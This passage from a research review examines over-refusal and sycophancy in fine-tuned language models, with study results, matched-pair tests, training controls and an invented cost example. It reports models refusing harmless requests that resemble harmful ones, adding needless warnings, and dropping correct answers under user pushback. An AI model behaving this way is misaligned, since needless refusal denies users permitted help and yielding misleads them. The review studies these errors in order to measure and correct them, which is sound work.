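*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated this similarity for the first token of the response, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes started high and stayed high throughout supervised fine-tuning. The training therefore taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two apart. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form, although the model still answered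 it.

Before safety training, their remedy adds a stage that adjusts the model's internal representations so that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes are further apart. The usual fine-tuning follows, on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The table compares this method with the usual training alone and with adding harmless look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. For each model, it shows the share of OR-Bench requests answered, then the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

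| Model | Usual safety training | Plus look-alikes in the data | Plus separation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

Adding look-alikes to the data helped only one of the three models. The separation stage helped all three and reduced safety only slightly. However, a judge preferred the two larger models' answers after this stage to answers from the usual training only about 46% of the time, and Llama-3's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

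Training can remove mistaken refusals and keep correct ones only if the model represents the two differently. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without training it. The mistaken refusals came from harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They computed the average direction from answered requests to each kind of refusal. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41, so they overlap only partly. This figure may overstate the overlap, because both directions start from the same point and even three equally spaced groups would give a cosine of 0.5.

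Removing the direction for correct refusals cut them from 65% to 20% and mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, so correct refusals fell more. Steering each task separately cut mistaken refusals to zero and correct ones to 30%. The sample contained only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so these results may not hold for other tasks. Qi and colleagues' decoding method also suggests that models encode more about the difference between malicious requests and harmless look-alikes than their refusals reflect. The method compares the model's next-token probabilities with those it gives when told to refuse everything, and promotes or suppresses refusal accordingly. In Qwen3-8B, it cut average refusals of look-alikes from 14.8% to 7.9%, while refusals of malicious requests stayed above 99%.

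### Which conditions matter

Shared features are the best-supported condition. When Xue and colleagues varied the similarity between harmful and harmless requests step by step, refusals changed with it. The link is weaker in the updating study. Gemma had the highest neuron overlap between yielding and updating, yet the union of pairs worked best on it, while Qwen3 had the lowest average overlap and the worst result. Qwen3 ranks highest by cosine similarity, which fits its result better. Shared features may therefore let avoidance spread, but nobody has found a measure of them that reliably predicts how far it will spread.

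A model is also more likely to avoid the behaviour when no training examples favour its moderate form, and the evidence for this factor is the closest to experimental. Adding updating pairs restored updating in Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, and adding matched harmless requests cut refusals of maths problems from 95.8% to 1.0%. But such examples don't always work. Llama-3.2 still lost updating with the union, two of the three models in Lu and colleagues' study did not improve on OR-Bench when the data included look-alikes, and the counsellor model lost persistence even with an equal mix. The proportions may explain part of the difference, since anti-pressure pairs made up 19% to 30% of the union for the Llama and Gemma models but 56% for Qwen3, where the union did worst.

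Training seems to reduce an excess most in models that often produce it. Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in the three models that yielded often, and failed in the one that didn't. But in the counselling study, the starting rate did not predict whether training went too far. Training may even do more harm to a model without an excess. Granite-4.1-8B, one of the models that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained, matched the human endorsement rate before training but not afterwards.

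Narrow training prompts are a plausible cause, but more varied prompts aren't enough to fix the problem. The 22,000 Alpaca instructions were far more varied than the 248 matched requests but did much less to prevent needless refusals. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched requests with looser rewrites, refusals of general requests rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%. The useful examples were harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. For the ibuprofen question, this suggests pairing examples that penalise needless cautions with prompts that do need a warning because one medically relevant detail has changed, such as the user taking a blood thinner.

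The amount of training is also a factor. In Lu and colleagues' runs, refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that resembled them rose together as training went on. In the social-sycophancy work, the endorsement rate on general advice fell from 0.834 after one round to 0.701 after two and 0.450 after three. It dropped below the human rate during training, and the loss did not show when this happened.

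### Reductions that did not overshoot

Training a model against too much of a behaviour often doesn't make it avoid the behaviour altogether. Llama-3.1 became both firmer and more open to evidence on PopQA, and Gemma did the same on three of four test sets when trained on the union. The reward models that learned to discount jargon ended close to the human rate.

The closest match to a target is on general advice, where the model's endorsement rate was 0.489 and the rate for people's replies was 0.496. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had tuned the method's prompts and settings on separate questions of the same kind until the rate was close to the human one. They then applied the method, without further tuning, to posts from a forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. The model excused fewer people whom the forum had blamed, as intended, but it also blamed more people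 whom the forum had cleared.

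## How to test for over-avoidance and correct it

A developer who tracks only the excess rate can't distinguish a model that never cautions anyone from one that cautions exactly the right people, because both have an excess rate of zero. The forum posts that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used exposed an overshoot because the model could err on them in either direction.

### Two error rates

The basic test needs two sets of prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't. Ideally, the prompts come in matched pairs that differ in one relevant fact. For example, someone asking about ibuprofen for a sore knee might mention that they take a blood thinner in one prompt and that they wear a knee brace in the other. Only the first needs a strong warning, although the topic, length and wording are nearly the same.

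Let $M$ be the share of prompts in the first set where the model leaves the behaviour out, and $E$ the share in the second set where it shows the behaviour anyway. Their complement is a measure of selectivity:

$$\Delta = 1 - M - E$$

A model that always shows the behaviour has $M=0$ and $E=1$, and one that never shows it has $M=1$ and $E=0$. Both have a selectivity of 0. When the behaviour is a matter of degree, a judge can mark whether each answer shows too little of it, about the right amount or too much.

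Some evaluations already count both errors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer under pushback, from progressive sycophancy, where it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses needless refusals alongside compliance with harmful requests.

### Changing only the situation

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a matched test for assistants that remember users' preferences. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version they have enough credit for a hand-poured cup, and in the other they can afford only the self-serve urn.

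The models first chose between four prepared replies, then wrote their own answers to the same prompts. The first three columns of figures come from the multiple-choice test and the last two from the written answers.

| Model | Uses preference when it fits | Uses it when it doesn't | Selectivity (points) | Written: used in both situations | Written: both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 88.7% | 9.3% |
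| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 57.6 | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.6 | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 56.6 | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 53.5 | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 51.3 | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 92.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-6 Astra misapplied the preference less often than Kimi K3, but it also applied the preference less often in cases that called for it, so it was no more selective.

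Most models did far worse when they had to write a reply than when they had to pick one. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations, but its own written answer told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop. A test for over-avoidance should therefore use answers the model writes itself.

The researchers also checked that the test measured what they intended. When they removed the situation from the multiple-choice prompts, selectivity fell to within 1.5 points of zero for all five models tested. When they removed the remembered preferences from the writing task, the answers still scored 7.5 to 16.3 out of 100 for matching the missing preference. A model that ignores the preference therefore wouldn't score zero on the writing task.

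They dropped pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities ("choose X if alone, but Y if with company"). But a developer testing for needless caution should count such answers, because that caution often takes this form, as when a model tells everyone what to do if they take a blood thinner.

PairPref tests finished models, so it can't show what caused their errors. It contributes the design of the test.

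### Measuring gains and side effects together

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four open models to the opinions of 13 American demographic groups, such as Republicans or people with a college degree. They used three methods for each model and group, which gave 156 versions. The first method only named the group in an instruction. The second fine-tuned the model on the group's most common survey answers, written as chat replies. The third ran DPO with these replies as the chosen responses and replies for other survey options as the rejected ones.

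The researchers measured how often a model favoured the group's most common answer on new questions, which was the intended gain, along with seven measures of sycophancy. The table averages three of these results over all models and groups. The untrained models matched the group's answer about 40% of the time.

| Method | Matches the group's answer | Accuracy lost to misleading users | Questions where a challenge turned a right answer wrong |
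|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 41% | 4.1 points | 13.0% |
| Chosen responses only | 45% | 7.6 points | 13.7% |
| DPO | 47% | 5.1 points | 12.2% |

DPO produced larger gains and did less damage than fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning used twice DPO's learning rate and each version was trained only once.

The seven measures often moved in opposite directions, so when the researchers averaged the changes for each version, opposing changes cancelled and the average movement looked half as large as it was. By that average, 9 of the 52 DPO versions had barely changed, although each had at least one measure that moved by more than a standard deviation.

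The "net sycophancy" measure has the same problem. It averages the change in accuracy over three cases: the user suggests the right answer, doubts the right answer, or suggests a wrong one. Lower scores count as better, so a model can improve its score by being misled more often. On Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 3.0 after DPO and 4.5 with the instruction alone. In the two cases where the user was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 6.4 points after DPO and 4.4 with the instruction alone. The definitions imply that right suggestions raised accuracy by about 22 points in both versions, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the model being misled more often.

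None of the rejected responses overdid anything, so the study provides little evidence about excess negatives. It does show why a developer should report each type of error separately.

### Controls that isolate the cause

A two-sided test can show that training changed a model, but not that the rejected responses caused the change. Four comparisons help narrow down the cause.

| Control | What it keeps | What a similar result would suggest |
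|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses only | The prompts and good answers | The rejected responses weren't needed |
| An instruction without training | The starting model | Training wasn't needed |
| DPO with shuffled labels | The text and number of updates | The labels didn't cause the change |
| DPO with swapped labels | The text and a consistent preference | The direction of the preference didn't matter |

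Fine-tuning on chosen responses is the most informative of these for excess negatives, because it caused about as much damage as DPO in some of the earlier experiments.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two examples of the instruction control. The milder instruction is for the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The firmer one is to treat claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

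Instructions can also cause over-avoidance. A stricter instruction in PairPref cut Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6% in the multiple-choice test, but it also reduced appropriate use in seven of the eight models. In GPT-6 Astra's written answers, the share of pairs in which the model used the preference in both situations fell by 17 points, but the share with both answers right rose by only 9. In counselling, an instruction improved attunement more than DPO did, but its effect on persistence was uncertain.

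Zhao and colleagues' comparison of Democrats and Republicans is close to a test with swapped labels, because the two training sets used the same questions with opposite preferences. Training on Democrats' answers made the models affirm users more, and training on Republicans' answers made them affirm users less by about the same amount. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three.

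### Shuffled labels and balanced opinions

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used DPO on 1,000 pairs about trivia to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT against sycophancy. In every prompt, a user states an answer and asks whether it is correct. When the user is wrong, the chosen response corrects them and the rejected one agrees. When the user is right, the chosen response agrees and the rejected one objects.

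If the behaviour is agreeing with the user, the first kind of pair contains an excess negative and the second is an ordinary pair. Pandey balanced the two kinds so that the models wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma.

These results can't show whether the balancing worked. A model that disagreed with everyone would have a rate of 0%, and Pandey doesn't report how often the trained models objected to users who were right.

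The control trained the same models on the same prompts, but randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Pandey compared it with the anti-sycophancy training using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect when a user is wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe's score on false statements went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral after the anti-sycophancy training, and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. In the control, the score changed by no more than 0.002. Pandey concludes that the training changed whether the models agreed, but left intact the internal signal that something was false. If so, the models still had the information needed to agree only with users who are right.

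Shuffled labels are a weak control for this purpose. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be labelled as chosen, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at a margin of 0, where DPO starts. The model may memorise some individual labels, but nothing pushes it in a consistent direction, so the probe had little reason to change. A stronger control would train on a consistent but irrelevant preference, such as for answers that repeat the question.

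Shuffled labels are better suited to testing whether the preference for correcting users caused the fall in sycophancy. Pandey doesn't report the sycophancy rate after training on shuffled labels, so this question remains open.

### Training towards a target

Several recent methods train on matched prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes a plain question and adds a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer. It then trains the model to answer the altered question the same way it answered the plain one. The target is clear because an opinion without evidence should not influence the answer. But the main evaluation measures how often the model picks the user's suggestion and how accurate it is when the user suggests nothing. If the suggestions are wrong, as in training, a model that avoids anything a user suggests would do well on both measures.

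Work on persuasion includes cases where the model should be persuaded. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used dialogues between models to create preference data for both resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones. Their method gave the best overall results on a mixture of the two. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) more directly compares a DPO dataset that only rewards resisting misinformation with one that adds pairs for accepting correct arguments. The added pairs change the amount of training as well as the balance.

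For refusals, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) separates harmful requests from wrongly refused ones in the model's internal representations. Lu, Xu and colleagues' separation stage, described earlier, does something similar. They trained that stage on XSTest's 250 harmless look-alikes and also used them as one of their five tests of over-refusal, so their OR-Bench results are better evidence that the method works on new requests.

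Other methods specify the intended level directly. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model selects the responses for fine-tuning, and a single coefficient penalises bending either towards the user's view or away from it, so the reward peaks between the two. The fine-tuning itself uses no rejected responses, which also avoids the problem of DPO learning only the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

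*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) turns the level into a dial. A model has to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum is correct, and a label in the prompt describes how suggestible the evaluator is. If the user is right, agreeing earns at least 1 point and disagreeing earns 0. If the user is wrong, disagreeing earns 1 point and agreeing earns $s$, the suggestibility. For $s$ below 1, a model that thinks the user is right with probability $p$ should agree when

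$$p > \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

At $s = 0.5$ the threshold is 1/3, and at $s = 0$ it is 1/2, which is the unbiased rule. Training uses labels from $s = 0.5$ to $s = 1.5$, but deployment uses $s = 0$, so the model has to extrapolate. It could overshoot and reject answers that are probably right.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) changes the DPO loss to promote a chosen trait, and for poetic language it adds a mask that depends on the topic. It scores each response at the point where the trait is strongest. That would be a poor way to control the number of cautions, because a response with one strong caution might score as high as a response with six.

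### A procedure

The following steps combine these methods with the earlier findings. No study has tested the whole sequence.

1. Write matched test prompts, decide the right amount of the behaviour for each, and keep these prompts out of training. Experiments support matched prompts as a test. Two people agreed on 99.25% of their judgements about when PairPref's preferences should apply, but agreement may be much lower for matters of tone, as it was for persistence in counselling.

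2. Measure how often the starting model shows too little and too much. The evidence for this step is mixed, since starting rates fitted the results for yielding to users but not those for counselling.

3. Build both kinds of pair from the model's own outputs. The counselling experiments suggest that this helps, but they don't establish it. If one error is so rare that it yields only a few dozen pairs, the developer should sample more responses before concluding that these pairs have no effect.

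4. Add prompts on which the stronger form is correct. For the blood-thinner question, the chosen answer would give a strong warning and the rejected one only the usual caution. This corrective step has the best experimental support: the joint training set in the rational-updating study mostly worked, as did harmless requests matched to harmful ones. Its use for excessive caution, praise or detail is an inference.

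5. Train at several values of $h$, with the same total number of pairs and several seeds at each, and run the controls alongside. The counselling sweep supports varying $h$, but no experiment has established a good value that carries over to other behaviours.

6. Plot $E$ against $M$, with one point for each run. Zhao and colleagues' results support keeping the measures separate.

7. Choose the run with the lowest total cost, using costs set before seeing the results. This is a rule of decision-making, and none of these studies has tested it on preference-trained models.

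### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a medical assistant at six values of $h$ and tests it on 200 prompts that need a strong warning and 200 matched prompts that don't. Among real users, a share $q = 0.3$ of questions need the warning. The developer decides that a missing warning costs $c = 10$ times as much as a needless one, so the expected cost per question is

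$$C = (1-q)\,E + q\,c\,M$$

| Training | Needless warnings ($E$) | Missing warnings ($M$) | Selectivity (points) | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% | 38 | 48.0 |
| $h = 0$ | 64% | 1% | 35 | 47.8 |
| $h = 0.1$ | 45% | 2% | 53 | 37.5 |
| $h = 0.25$ | 25% | 4% | 71 | 29.5 |
| $h = 0.5$ | 12% | 11% | 77 | 41.4 |
| $h = 0.75$ | 5% | 27% | 68 | 84.5 |
| $h = 1$ | 1% | 62% | 37 | 186.7 |

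Training only on excess pairs almost eliminates needless warnings, but the weighted error is nearly four times that of the uncorrected model. Selectivity is highest at $h=0.5$ because it counts both errors equally. The weighted error is lowest at $h=0.25$, where a quarter of the harmless prompts still get a needless warning.

The developer doesn't need to know the exact penalty for each kind of error, since $h=0.25$ has the lowest total penalty as long as a missing warning is between about 4 and 23 times as bad as a needless one. Uncertainty in the error rates is a bigger worry. A 4% rate of missing warnings is only eight answers out of 200, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. If the true rate were 8%, the total penalty at $h=0.25$ would be 41.5, about the same as at $h=0.5$. The developer should test both settings on more prompts that need a warning before choosing between them.
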